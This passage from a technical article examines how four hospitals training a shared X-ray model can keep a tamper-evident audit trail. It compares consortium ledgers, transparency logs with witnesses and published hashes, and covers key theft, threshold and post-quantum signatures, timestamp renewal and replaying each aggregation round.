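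If C and D collude, the guarantee fails. They send A a version of block 8 without C's faulty update and send B a version with it. A, C and D sign the first version, and B, C and D sign the second. Both have three valid signatures, and a regulator who reads A's copy sees nothing wrong. The fraud requires messages between A and B to arrive late, and A and B expose it when they compare block hashes. C's and D's signatures on two different blocks for the same position then prove who cheated. A thief with a copy of D's node key would also count as a malicious node, so one dishonest hospital and one stolen key would be enough.

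SmartBFT also makes it harder to suppress records. Under Raft, B's software sends its transaction to one orderer, but under SmartBFT it sends the transaction to all of them. If the leader leaves the transaction out for too long, the other orderers replace the leader. A peer downloads full blocks from one orderer and only the block headers from the rest, and switches to another orderer if the first appears to be withholding blocks.

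SmartBFT is slower than Raft. In a test by Barger and colleagues on a local network, SmartBFT with seven nodes processed about 2,500 transactions per second and Raft with five nodes about 13,000. Between data centres around the world, the figures were 1,200 and 3,000. The hospitals write only 65 records in the entire run, so either is far faster than they need. The number of organisations is the harder constraint. LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Fabric v3* gives four nodes as the minimum for SmartBFT and recommends at least seven in production, so that the network can still tolerate a faulty node while another is down for maintenance.

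Many consortia may not be using SmartBFT, which protects against malicious orderers. LF Decentralized Trust (2024), the foundation that hosts Fabric, released version 3.0, the first with SmartBFT, in September 2024. In mid-2026, according to Hyperledger Fabric's release documentation, the long-term support release was still version 2.5, which lacks this protection. LF Decentralized Trust's *Fabric & Fabric-X Annual Report* describes the 3.x line as in active production use. Anyone auditing a Fabric ledger should therefore ask which version and ordering protocol it used when it recorded the run.

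### Publishing the latest block hash

One remedy for collusion, usually called external anchoring, is for every hospital to publish the hash of the latest block outside the group after each round. A hospital could send the hash to the regulator, print it in a newspaper, as Surety does, or sign it and enter it in Rekor. Over 12 rounds, each hospital would publish only 384 bytes of hashes. Crosby and Wallach suggest the same for a log with one operator, who can publish each root where all auditors will see the same value.

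Publishing one block's hash fixes the contents of the whole chain up to that block. If C and D had split the ledger in round 7, A and B would publish different hashes for block 8, and the regulator would see the conflict without access to any hospital's node. Anchoring also makes it detectable if all four hospitals agree to rewrite blocks that a published hash already covers, which no quorum can prevent.

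A published hash protects records only against changes made after publication. Hospitals that publish once per round can still agree to change that round's records before the hash goes out, and a consortium that anchors once a year leaves up to a year of records open to such changes. Somebody also has to compare the published hash with the ledger and keep the records themselves, because a hash can't restore deleted records.

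### Trusted hardware and the Confidential Consortium Framework

The nodes of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) run inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that can issue a signed report of the code they are running. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that combines these environments with a ledger replicated across several nodes, and separates the operators of the nodes from the consortium that governs them. A cloud company could run every machine while the four hospitals decide on the rules, which would suit hospitals without staff to look after a node. The hospitals would no longer need most node operators to be honest, but they would depend much more on the processor maker and on its isolation having no flaws.

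VAMP uses the CCF ledger to fix the order of manifests. According to Stokes and colleagues, VAMP writes each uploaded manifest or its hash to the ledger, and CCF issues a receipt that a user can check later without querying the ledger. With this fixed order, the regulator could detect the trick that defeated its sample of X-rays. If hospital D alters its images and signs a new manifest with the old date, the new manifest appears in the ledger after the model that D supposedly trained on those images. However, VAMP's designers assume that the ledger is secure, so the system relies on the third premise without testing it.

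### Does a consortium add anything to a log with witnesses?

| Design | Deleting or reordering old records | Showing two readers different versions |
|---|---|---|
| Database with audit log | Unnoticed unless a reader kept a copy | Unnoticed unless readers compare records |
| Hash chain | A reader with an old hash notices on rereading the chain | Unnoticed unless readers compare hashes |
| Transparency log with witnesses | The consistency proof fails and honest witnesses don't sign | Takes several dishonest witnesses |
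| Consortium ledger with Raft | The altered copy differs from the other members' copies | Takes one dishonest orderer |
| Consortium ledger with SmartBFT | The altered copy differs from the other members' copies | Takes two of four orderers |

The best-known test for whether a project needs a blockchain is the flowchart in Wüst and Gervais's *Do you need a Blockchain?*, which Gerard (2018) restates as a series of questions under the same title. A project has no use for a blockchain if it stores no data, if only one party writes, if a trusted third party is always online, or if all the writers trust each other. If the writers are known but don't all trust each other, a consortium ledger may be suitable, and whether it should be public depends on who needs to verify it. Gerard, a critic of blockchains, thinks the flowchart is too favorable to them.

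A company that trains a model alone doesn't need a consortium blockchain. *When Does a Blockchain Make Sense?*, which sets out the same criteria, advises using an ordinary database when only one party writes to it, because a blockchain would be slower and give no additional guarantee. The flowchart doesn't cover an outside auditor who distrusts the company and needs evidence of tampering. A transparency log can meet that need, as long as its witnesses don't work for the company.

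The four hospitals meet most of the flowchart's conditions for a consortium blockchain. They store data, there are several writers, the writers know each other, and each has a reason to play down its own mistakes. Whether they need one then depends on whether a trusted third party is available. The regulator might run the log, or the hospitals might use a public one. A transparency log with witnesses isn't strictly a trusted third party, because its design assumes that the operator might cheat, but it fills the same role in the flowchart and requires far less trust.

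The argument against a consortium is largely that outside witnesses can give the same protection with less work. Suppose four outside organisations act as witnesses and readers accept a root only if three of them have signed it. For readers to accept two conflicting roots, at least two witnesses would have to sign both. SmartBFT with four hospitals gives the same protection. A witness only has to remember one root and check a short proof, whereas a Fabric member has to run a peer and an orderer, and the documentation recommends a separate certificate authority for each organisation.

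The hospitals are also poor witnesses against each other. If their shared model harms patients, all four have the same reason to remove record 38, and only two of them are needed to show the regulator a false history. Independent witnesses have no such motive. The quorum formula gives the number of dishonest nodes a ledger can tolerate, but not the likelihood that members with a common interest will act together. Nodes that run identical software can also fail together. A fault like the deadlock that the Fabric developers fixed in the BFT code in May 2025 could stop every orderer at the same time.

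DSHR's Blog (2018) reports a more basic objection, which Wüst and Gervais raised after examining supply chains, that a blockchain is pointless when the system depends on trusting whoever enters the data. Training records have the same problem, since only hospital B sees its images. But the objection seems too strong for an audit trail, because a ledger or a log would still expose a later change to an entry that B had made honestly.

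A consortium can reject a bad record before it takes effect. In the hospitals' chaincode, an update that names the wrong starting model fails at endorsement. A transparency log would accept the update, and a monitor could flag it only afterwards. If the aggregator's software waits for a valid ledger entry before merging an update, this check also blocks the faulty merge. This is probably the best reason to build a consortium ledger for training, though it has more to do with controlling the run than auditing it.

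A second advantage is that nobody outside the group can close the ledger or refuse an entry. Sigstore plans to replace its public log periodically and eventually to switch off the 2025 instance, and Rekor's new version no longer stores attestations, so publishers have to keep their own. Coin Center, an advocacy group for cryptocurrency technology, argues that a shared database lets parties who distrust each other write to it without a gatekeeper. It also tells readers to ask whether a gatekeeper would be a problem. For records that a court may want in 15 years, a gatekeeper that might shut down is a drawback. But consortia also end, usually when the project's funding does, and then someone still has to look after the copies.

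Someone who edits an old block can recompute the links, as with any hash chain, so Marchioro and colleagues overstate what the consortium provides when they write that linking blocks makes tampering with old data "computationally infeasible". The obstacle to tampering is the copies and signatures that other organisations hold. Witnesses or a published hash provide the same obstacle with less work.

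For the hospitals, a sensible minimum would be a transparency log with the regulator and a few outside bodies as witnesses. A consortium ledger makes sense if the hospitals also want shared rules for which updates enter the model. It should then run SmartBFT and publish its block hashes outside the group. The added complexity can be hard to justify. Substra, the software behind the MELLODDY drug-discovery network, had a consortium ledger, but its developers later removed it.

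## Stolen keys, dishonest key holders and ageing cryptography

Witnesses and quorums fix the order of the records, while signatures link each record to a named party. The second premise, that the named party wrote each record, therefore depends on each party's control of its private key. A thief can copy a key, and an owner can sign a false record and later blame a thief. Over decades, the signature scheme may also weaken enough for someone to forge signatures without stealing a key.

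### A theft in round 7

Suppose a thief copies hospital D's signing key from a server during round 7 of the 12. In round 8, while D's software is down for maintenance, the thief submits an update in D's name. D's staff don't notice because they don't compare the ledger with the hospital's own list of updates. In round 10 the thief submits again, a few minutes before D. The hospitals' chaincode accepts one update per hospital per round, so it rejects D's genuine update as a duplicate, and D's staff discover the break-in.

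The thief could sign different things in the meantime, depending on which key was stolen. In Fabric, the peer, the orderer and the software that submits records each have their own key. The submitting software's key is enough to forge updates and dataset manifests. The peer's key would supply one of the three endorsements a record needs, and the orderer's key would supply one signature towards a conflicting block.

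The thief cannot use any of these keys to insert a record into rounds 1 to 6, because the other three hospitals already hold those blocks. A forged record appears in the ledger after the existing records, whatever date the thief writes on it.

A signature alone gives no such protection, because the signer chooses the date. The thief could write a second "version 3" of D's dataset manifest with a different Merkle root, date it to the week before training, and sign it. The regulator would then have two validly signed manifests and no way to tell which came first. Without an outside record of the order of signing, one theft casts doubt on everything D's key has signed, even years earlier.

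Replacing keys on a schedule doesn't solve this by itself. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes a software package registry that countersigns each package with the time it accepted it. The registry also publishes its old keys with their periods of validity, so users can check which key was valid at that time. This works for routine replacement, but because the registry writes the time itself, a thief with a retired key could write a time from that key's period and pass the check. McCann's threat model excludes stolen keys and leaves them to access control, rotation and special hardware.

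### What revocation leaves open

After D reports the theft, the other hospitals have to stop accepting the key. According to Hyperledger Fabric's *MSP Identity Validity Rules*, an organisation's membership settings may contain a list of revoked certificates. According to IntellectEU's *Certificate Revokation*, a manual for software that manages Fabric networks, a revoked certificate first appears only on a local list, which the operator then has to synchronise across all the network's channels (its separate ledgers). Until then, peers elsewhere will go on accepting the thief's records.

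Revocation in round 10 stops new forgeries but leaves four updates from rounds 7 to 10 (records 39, 44, 49 and 54) with D's valid signature. In this example, D wrote 39 and 49 and the thief wrote 44 and 54, but the signatures can't be used to tell them apart. D can identify its own updates by comparing the hashes with its files, but the regulator would then be relying on D's account and any surviving server logs. She could ask D to repeat the training behind each update and compare the results, though hardware noise might prevent an exact match.

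The start of the doubtful period is also an estimate. The standard format for revocation lists has separate fields for the date of revocation and the date when the owner thinks the key was compromised. D would take that second date from its server logs, which the thief may have edited. If the break-in happened in round 5, the hospitals would be trusting two rounds that they should doubt.

The model is also in doubt, since every shared version from round 8 onwards contains the thief's update. A cautious consortium would go back to the shared model from round 6 (record 35) and repeat four rounds. It could do this because the ledger identifies that model exactly and shows that it predates the suspected theft.

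### An owner who blames a thief

A dishonest hospital can exploit the same uncertainty. Suppose nobody stole D's key, but in round 9 D trained on a mislabelled batch and signed the update, and patients were later harmed. D can falsely claim that somebody copied its key in round 7, which security researchers call repudiation. D could even leak its own key to make the claim more believable. With signatures alone, a leak would let D deny every document it had ever signed. The ledger limits the denial to records entered after the alleged theft.

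Cryptography can't show whether D is lying, because a real theft and an invented one leave identical signatures. D's theft report is somewhat more believable if D entered it before anyone knew about the harmed patients, and the ledger shows when D entered it. The consortium can also agree in advance that each hospital is responsible for everything its key signs until it reports a theft, much as a bank might treat a lost card. That gives D a reason to guard the key and report quickly. The rule settles who is responsible, but an auditor still can't tell who wrote record 49.

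An honest key holder can also be deceived. McCann cites the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, as a case in which signing failed because an attacker had manipulated the key holder.

### Theft from the authority that admits members

Each hospital's certificate comes from a certificate authority, and Hyperledger Fabric's *Membership* explains that a Fabric network usually recognises an organisation's members by the authorities it trusts to issue their identities. Someone who steals the authority's key can make a new key and issue a certificate for it in D's name, without needing D's own key. Revoking that certificate achieves little, since the thief can issue another straight away. The consortium has to stop trusting the authority and give D new certificates from a different one.

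Something like this happened to the web in October 2026. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a researcher called Wayne signed a message with each of the private keys of eight intermediate authorities run by the company eMudhra, which proved that he had the keys. Kumar (2026), in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, reports that six of the authorities issued website certificates and two issued certificates for signing software. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, adds that recovering the keys took under a second. Firefox and Chrome blocked the authorities on 17 October, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. But many other programs ignore revocation lists, and they kept trusting the authorities until someone updated the software.

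The hospitals have only four peers to update. They can also limit the damage by giving each hospital a separate authority, as Fabric's documentation recommends. A thief who broke into D's authority could then impersonate only D. If the hospitals shared one authority, he might be able to create members of all four and collect the three endorsements himself. Fabric stores the submitter's certificate with each record, so D can search the ledger for certificates it never requested.

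### Hardware that keeps the key inside

D can generate its key inside a chip that signs on request and is designed never to reveal the key. Many computers already contain such a chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and organisations with more at stake buy dedicated hardware security modules. A thief who takes over D's server can still use the chip to sign forged updates, but only until D regains control of the server. Signatures made after that are no longer in doubt, even if nobody revokes the key.

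An attacker can extract a key from a TPM chip, and Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, guesses that doing so costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. That might deter someone who wants to spoil an X-ray model, but probably not a government. The chips also become outdated. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only two kinds of signing key, and there is now doubt about one of them.

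To sign models quickly, Sentry, the system by Gan and Ghodsi, copies the private key into the graphics processor's memory. A chip designed to keep the key from leaving it can't protect that copy. The risk is smaller if the key is short-lived, as keys usually are in Sigstore, which Sentry uses.

### Splitting the key

Threshold signing divides a key into shares so that, for example, any two of three people can sign together and none can sign alone. The usual method hides the key in a straight line. Take the key to be 7 and do all the arithmetic modulo 11 (keep only the remainder after dividing by 11). Choose a random slope, say 3, which gives

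f(x) = 7 + 3x

The three shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Anyone with the first two shares can find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and then the key, 10 − 3 = 7. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line through that point. Real keys are far larger numbers. In a threshold signature, each holder computes part of the signature from their own share and software combines the parts, so nobody ever rebuilds the key.

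For hospital D, this means a thief has to break into two computers, or a dishonest clerk has to recruit a colleague. McCann notes that The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates, combines threshold signing with separate roles and key rotation so it can survive a stolen key.

The protection depends on how well the holders are separated. Ronin, a blockchain that served the online game Axie Infinity, had nine validators, and withdrawals from its bridge to Ethereum needed five of their signatures. Ronin counted separate signatures instead of combining shares, but the principle is the same. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. By its own account, a fifth had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in late 2021 to cope with heavy traffic, and nobody withdrew the permission when the arrangement ended. In March 2022 attackers who had got into Sky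 Mavis's systems used all five signatures to take about 600 million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency. The hospitals face a similar risk if C and D rent their nodes from one hosting company, because a single break-in would give the thief two of the four orderers, enough to split the ledger.

Sky Mavis took six days to notice the 2022 theft from its Ronin bridge, and did so only because a user couldn't withdraw money. No customer is waiting for a training record, so a forged one could easily go unnoticed for longer.

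Signers who keep their keys safe can still approve the wrong thing. In February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in ether from the exchange Bybit. They had altered the web page through which several employees jointly approved transfers, so the employees saw an ordinary transfer but signed a different one. D's signers would be even easier to fool, because they approve a 32-byte hash and can't tell by reading it what it represents. To check it, each signer would need to recompute the hash from the files on a separate machine.

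### Keys that change as they are used

Another approach accepts that thieves will sometimes succeed and protects what D signed before the theft. Bellare and Yee (1997), in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, and Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed logs in which the secret key changes constantly. In a simple version, D starts with a random key K₁, uses it to authenticate the entries of round 1, computes

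K₂ = SHA-256(K₁)

and erases K₁. The same step follows every round. A thief who arrives in round 7 finds K₇ and can compute K₈ and all later keys. To forge an entry from round 6 he needs K₆, which would mean running the hash function backwards.

These early designs use the same secret for writing and checking entries, so anyone who can check the log can also forge it. Bellare and Miner (1999) removed this limitation with a forward-secure signature, in which the private key changes but the public key stays the same. The hospitals could get the same effect more crudely if D made 12 key pairs before training, published the public keys, and destroyed each private key at the end of its round.

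Forward security does not protect round 7 or later rounds. It also relies on D erasing the old keys, and a forgotten backup may still hold them. More importantly, it doesn't restrain D itself. A hospital that plans to rewrite its history can keep K₃, and only an outside record of the order of events, such as the ledger, stops it from using the key later.

### Sigstore's short-lived certificates

Sigstore goes further and keeps no long-term signing key. The certificate that D's software gets by logging in is valid for about ten minutes. A verifier checks that the logged time of signing falls within those ten minutes, so a thief who finds the key a week later can't use it without a false timestamp.

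Signing now depends on a login instead of a key, and logins can be stolen too. McCann describes how an attacker gained access to a maintainer's account in 2021 and published malicious versions of ua-parser-js, a software package with over 7 million downloads a week. A thief with D's login could obtain any number of genuine certificates, and D could detect this only if somebody there watches the public log. The login provider and Sigstore's certificate authority could also impersonate D, so relying on them requires a lot of trust from a hospital that joined a consortium to avoid depending on one company.

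Sigstore suits software teams that already sign in to all their tools. For the hospitals, the better default seems to be a key in a hardware module that requires two people to approve each use, plus a weekly check of the ledger for records that D doesn't recognise.

### When the algorithm weakens

All these measures assume that nobody can work out a private key from its public key. If someone could, the effect would resemble the theft of every hospital's key at once. The public keys are in certificates that anyone on the ledger can read, so there would be no break-in to discover and no date from which to doubt the signatures.

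RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes has the private key. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports that on 19 September 2026 he used Claude to factor a 270-digit (896-bit) challenge number into two 135-digit primes. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that the work ran on idle graphics processors and that the previous record had stood for only 16 days. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that in November AI agents found a cheaper way to forge signatures for 1024-bit keys.

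Records signed with 1024-bit keys therefore need attention now. By the standard formula for the best factoring method, factoring a 1024-bit number takes only about 30 times as much work as factoring Weis's. A 2048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much, so 2048-bit keys look safe from this method for some time.

The more pressing doubt is about elliptic curves, which most newer systems use because their keys and signatures are small. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but the agency hasn't said which ones.

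Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves, including the common P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. He points out that the NSA tells operators to look for these curves but still allows RSA and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already preferred P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits in its older guidance. Garrett's observation supports Valsorda's inference, since cryptographers normally consider P-256 stronger than 2048-bit RSA, yet the NSA allows 2048-bit RSA for old equipment and not P-256.

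Google's next step also fits Valsorda's reading. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Officials say there is no "immediate and widespread threat", which could mean that an attack exists but is expensive. A careful auditor should treat P-256 as suspect without assuming that anyone can forge P-256 signatures today.

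This affects the hospitals directly because Fabric signs transactions with ECDSA, normally on P-256. Hyperledger Fabric's release notes list only Ed25519 as an alternative, available since version 3.0. McCann's registry also uses Ed25519. Chrome's deadline won't push a consortium to change because it doesn't cover private certificate authorities, as Hurst (2026) explains in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*.

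If P-256 fails, an outsider could forge three valid orderer signatures on a block the hospitals never saw. The hospitals' copies and any hashes published outside the group would still expose the fake, because their reliability depends on SHA-256 and on who kept them. A member who joined later and had only signatures to check couldn't tell which chain was real.

### ML-DSA or hash-based signatures

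The US standards agency NIST has published two main replacements. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions and builds on an old idea. To sign a single bit, D first publishes the hashes of two secret numbers, then reveals one number to sign 0 or the other to sign 1. Signing a 256-bit hash takes 256 such pairs. Each set of pairs is safe to use only once, so the standard uses trees of hashes to join a vast number of one-time and few-time keys under a single public key.

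On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems far faster than earlier methods when the lattices are very large. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speedup appears only when the ring degree is extremely large. ML-DSA fixes the ring degree at 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that using the algorithm to attack even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is infeasible. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up the move to them.

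The panel nevertheless expects the attack to improve, and lattice schemes can fail quickly. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude Mythos Preview had recovered working signing keys from two challenge public keys for HAWK-256 in a few hours on one server. HAWK is a candidate that NIST has not standardised. A record that has to convince a court in 2041 should probably not depend on lattice schemes alone.

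The usual objection to hash-based signatures is that they are large. This example assumes that each of the hospitals' 65 records carries seven signatures: one from the submitter, three from endorsers and three from orderers.

| Scheme | One signature | All 455 signatures | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 64 bytes | 29 KB | Elliptic curves |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 2.1 MB | Lattices |
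| SLH-DSA, 256-bit, small version | 29,792 bytes | 13.6 MB | Hash functions |

Even the largest total is only slightly larger than one 10-megabyte X-ray. The difference in size would matter for a ledger that handles thousands of transactions per second, and SLH-DSA also signs much more slowly, but these are minor drawbacks for a training run. The best argument for SLH-DSA is that the audit trail already depends on hash functions. If SHA-256 failed, the Merkle roots and block links would fail too, so a hash-based signature adds almost no new way for the trail to fail.

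ML-DSA is the more practical choice for everyday records, and Ryan reports that some systems already sign software and certificates with it. CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support and encourages hybrids of schemes with different foundations. Signing each record with both schemes would take the hospitals under 16 megabytes in total, and a forger would have to break both. Fabric would have to support them first. Until it does, the hospitals could use P-384 where their software accepts it, and use SLH-DSA outside Fabric to sign the hash they publish after each round.

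### Renewing old timestamps

NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines agility as the ability to replace algorithms while systems keep running. An archive needs more than this, because new algorithms don't protect records that already carry old signatures. Nobody can re-sign record 38 in place without changing its block's hash, and hospital C might refuse to sign again or no longer exist.

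Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described the remedy in 1992. Someone puts a fresh timestamp around the old evidence while the old algorithm is still sound. For the hospitals it would work like this:

1. In early 2027 they collect the final block hash, the signatures on the blocks, and the certificates and revocation lists needed to check them.
2. An outside time-stamping service signs a hash of this bundle and the date, using ML-DSA, SLH-DSA or both.
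3. In 2041 a court checks the new signature, which shows that the bundle existed in early 2027. It then checks the P-256 signatures inside. If nobody could forge P-256 in early 2027, they are genuine.
4. Before the 2027 algorithms weaken, a service wraps the bundle again with their successors.

A weakening hash function is more work to deal with. Once people can find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, a new timestamp on the old Merkle root no longer proves which X-rays the root covers. Before that happens, Hospital D would have to reread all 10 terabytes, build a second tree with a stronger hash, and have the service timestamp both roots together. The regulator could check that both trees cover the same images by sampling 300 of them and asking for each image's path to both roots.

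Renewal has to happen before the old algorithm fails, and the public may learn of the failure late. If someone could already forge P-256 signatures in November 2026, a bundle wrapped in 2027 might include forgeries made in between, and the new timestamp would preserve them along with the genuine records. A block hash printed in a newspaper in 2024 avoids this problem because its date doesn't depend on a signature.

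Somebody also has to be responsible for the renewals in the 2030s, long after the project's money has run out. The regulator or a national archive is more likely than the consortium to still exist then.

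## Recording each round when several organisations train one model

Each training round adds five records to the hospitals' ledger: one for each hospital's update and one for the new shared model. The records contain hashes, and the files stay in ordinary storage. Suppose the X-ray model has 25 million parameters, so that each file takes up about 100 megabytes. Round 7 then goes like this:

1. Fetch. Each hospital reads the hash of the current shared model in record 35, downloads the file and recomputes the hash before using it.
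2. Train. Each hospital trains on its own images, with settings the group fixed beforehand, and gets an update.
3. Store. It puts the update where the aggregator can reach it, for example on a shared server or on IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds files by their hash.
4. Sign. It signs a record that names the update and its starting model, and submits it to the ledger through Fabric's usual steps.
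5. Combine. At the deadline the aggregator downloads the four files, checks them against the ledger and averages them.
6. Publish. The aggregator stores the new shared model and signs record 40, which gives its hash and lists the updates that went into it.

An update that passes step 5 affects every later model. *iGRAIL* (Das, Banerjee and Mohanty, 2026) describes a system for healthcare organisations that checks each update at this point. Each participant encrypts its update, hashes it together with its identity, the round number and a nonce (a number used only once), and signs the result. The software merges the update only if the sender has permission, the file matches its hash, the signature is valid, the round is current and the nonce is new. The last two conditions stop an attacker from resubmitting a genuine update from an earlier round. In tests, the system accepted a valid update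 and rejected a tampered one, a resubmitted one and one from an unauthorised sender.

The checks took 0.045 seconds of a 37.1-second run, which covered 20 rounds on 100,000 diabetes records with three simulated participants. Das and colleagues used an Ethereum test network and warn that their transaction timings leave out the delays of a real network. They also simulated an attack from round 6. Accuracy collapsed in ordinary federated learning and stayed fairly steady with the gate, but the two systems faced different attacks. The ordinary system received a distorted update, while the gated one received a tampered file, which a hash check is bound to reject. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a distorted update with a valid signature would have passed the gate too.

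### Why the files stay off the ledger

Every peer keeps a full copy of the ledger. The hospitals' run produces 61 model files (the starting model, 48 updates and 12 shared models) totalling 6.1 gigabytes, while their hashes take up 1,952 bytes. Storing the files on the ledger would use about 24 gigabytes across the four peers, which the hospitals could manage. The same run with a language model of 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would need about 8.5 terabytes on every peer. *ChainLearn* (2026), a design for medical imaging, limits each entry to two hashes, two scores and the name of the model's architecture.

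There are stronger reasons than size to keep model files off the blockchain. Balla and Lalis (2026) point out in *AuditFL* that an update can leak information about the training data behind it, and that nobody can remove a file from an old block without breaking the hash links. Their ledger also never downloads model files when it checks a block, so a slow or missing file can't hold up the other records.

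### Replaying the round

To audit round 7, the regulator needs records 35 to 40, the averaging rule, and the files for the old shared model and the four updates. She hashes each file, compares the hash with the one on the ledger, and checks that every update lists record 35 as its starting point. She then averages the updates, adds the result to the old model and hashes the new model. If this hash matches the one in record 40, the aggregator combined exactly these updates by the agreed rule. The download is 500 megabytes and the averaging takes seconds.

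For example, one parameter is 500 before the round, and the hospitals' updates would change it by +4 (A), +2 (B), −6 (C) and +4 (D). The total is 4 and the average is 1, so the new value should be 501. If the aggregator had quietly dropped C's update, the average would be 10/3 and the published value about 503.3.

A hash comparison works only if the regulator's calculation matches the aggregator's to the last bit. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Even that small a difference in one of 25 million parameters produces a completely different hash. AuditFL therefore sorts the updates by identifier before the coordinator combines them. The hospitals would also have to fix the weight of each update, the number format, the software version and the way the program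 writes the file, since a file that includes its save date would never match. Graphics processors often add numbers in an unpredictable order, so an ordinary processor is safer for averaging. Converting the updates to whole numbers before adding them would also help, because whole numbers give the same total in any order.

If the hashes still differ, the regulator can compare the two models directly. Differences in the last digits suggest rounding, but a larger difference, such as 503.3 instead of 501, suggests a more serious problem.

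The replay starts from the updates, so it doesn't check how the hospitals produced them. Repeating hospital C's local training would require C's images, and hardware noise might keep the results from matching. This audit would therefore miss the bug in C's update (record 38). Balla and Lalis describe the same procedure and rank it below a cryptographic proof of correct aggregation but above trusting a coordinator who publishes nothing.

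### AuditFL with up to 200 clients

Balla and Lalis built AuditFL for a network that anyone can join. A participant, or client, locks up a deposit to reserve a ticket for the round, trains the model, publishes the hash of its update, and later claims back the deposit and any reward. One party, the task coordinator, still averages the updates. Balla and Lalis tested the system for 12 rounds on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, with between 1 and 200 clients whose shares of the digits differed.

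With N clients and R rounds, the number of transactions is

2 + R(2N + 2) + N

With N clients, installing the program on the blockchain and listing the task take two transactions. Each round takes one transaction to fund the rewards, N to reserve tickets, N to publish hashes and one to finish, or 2N + 2 in total. At the end, each client makes one claim, which adds N transactions. For 200 clients and 12 rounds, that gives 2 + 12 × 402 + 200 = 5,026, the number Balla and Lalis counted.

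The run with 200 clients stored 2,413 model files off the ledger, totalling 144.9 mebibytes (a mebibyte is about 1.05 megabytes). Their identifiers took 0.163 mebibytes, about 1/887 as much space. Each file was only about 60 kilobytes. With the hospitals' 100-megabyte files, the ratio would exceed a million.

AuditFL's record-keeping didn't affect accuracy, which was exactly the same as with ordinary federated learning at every number of clients tested, from 89.65% with one to 89.21% with 200. This is expected because both versions averaged the same updates.

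AuditFL is designed for a public chain, but Balla and Lalis ran it on a local test chain, so their results don't include the delays of a public network. *Dataset of round-level federated learning and layer-2 blockchain overhead* describes a trial on a live public chain, which recorded every round of training on ten Raspberry Pi computers.

A consortium like the hospitals' doesn't need tickets, deposits or rewards, because its members know each other. The hospitals write N + 1 records at the start and R(N + 1) update and model records after that, 65 in total. For 200 members the total would be 2,613, about half of AuditFL's. Reserving tickets and publishing hashes used about 87% of AuditFL's gas, the unit in which Ethereum-type chains measure and charge for computation. Fabric has no such charge. On many public chains, participants wait for several more blocks before they treat an entry as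 final, whereas a SmartBFT block is final once a quorum has signed it.

The hospitals could also replay each round as it happens. If each one repeated the averaging on its own server and endorsed record 40 only when the hash matched, a wrong average would never become the official model. But every hospital would then see the others' updates, and some may refuse to allow that.

### How long a ledger entry takes

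Waiting for the ledger adds little time to a training round. *PenTiDef* (2026), a system that trains detectors for network attacks, stores its model files on IPFS and their hashes on a Fabric ledger with three organisations and six peers. With the whole network running on one computer, writing a record took 0.11 to 0.22 seconds on average and about 2.1 seconds at most. *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (2025) reports an average of 0.145 seconds for Fabric with four Raft nodes and 0.285 seconds with 13.

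The hospitals will probably see times closer to PenTiDef's maximum, because Fabric's orderers by default wait up to two seconds to fill a block, and five records a round will never fill one. Even so, waiting for 65 records would take about two minutes over the whole run.

Requiring more validators to sign each block adds a small delay. Elmahallawy and Jodeiri Akbarfam (2025), in *Decentralized Trust for Space AI*, built a ledger for competing satellite operators who train a model together. Blocks became final in 0.16 seconds when one of five validators had to sign and in 0.35 seconds when all five did.

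### One root for many updates

A hospital may want to commit to far more than one update per round. With batches of 256 images, a single pass through hospital B's 1,048,576 X-rays takes 4,096 steps. If B saves a checkpoint every 64 steps, it has 64 files per round, and recording each one separately would overload the ledger. B can instead build a Merkle tree over the 64 file hashes and publish the signed root. To verify checkpoint 23 against that root, an auditor needs the file and six hashes (192 bytes).

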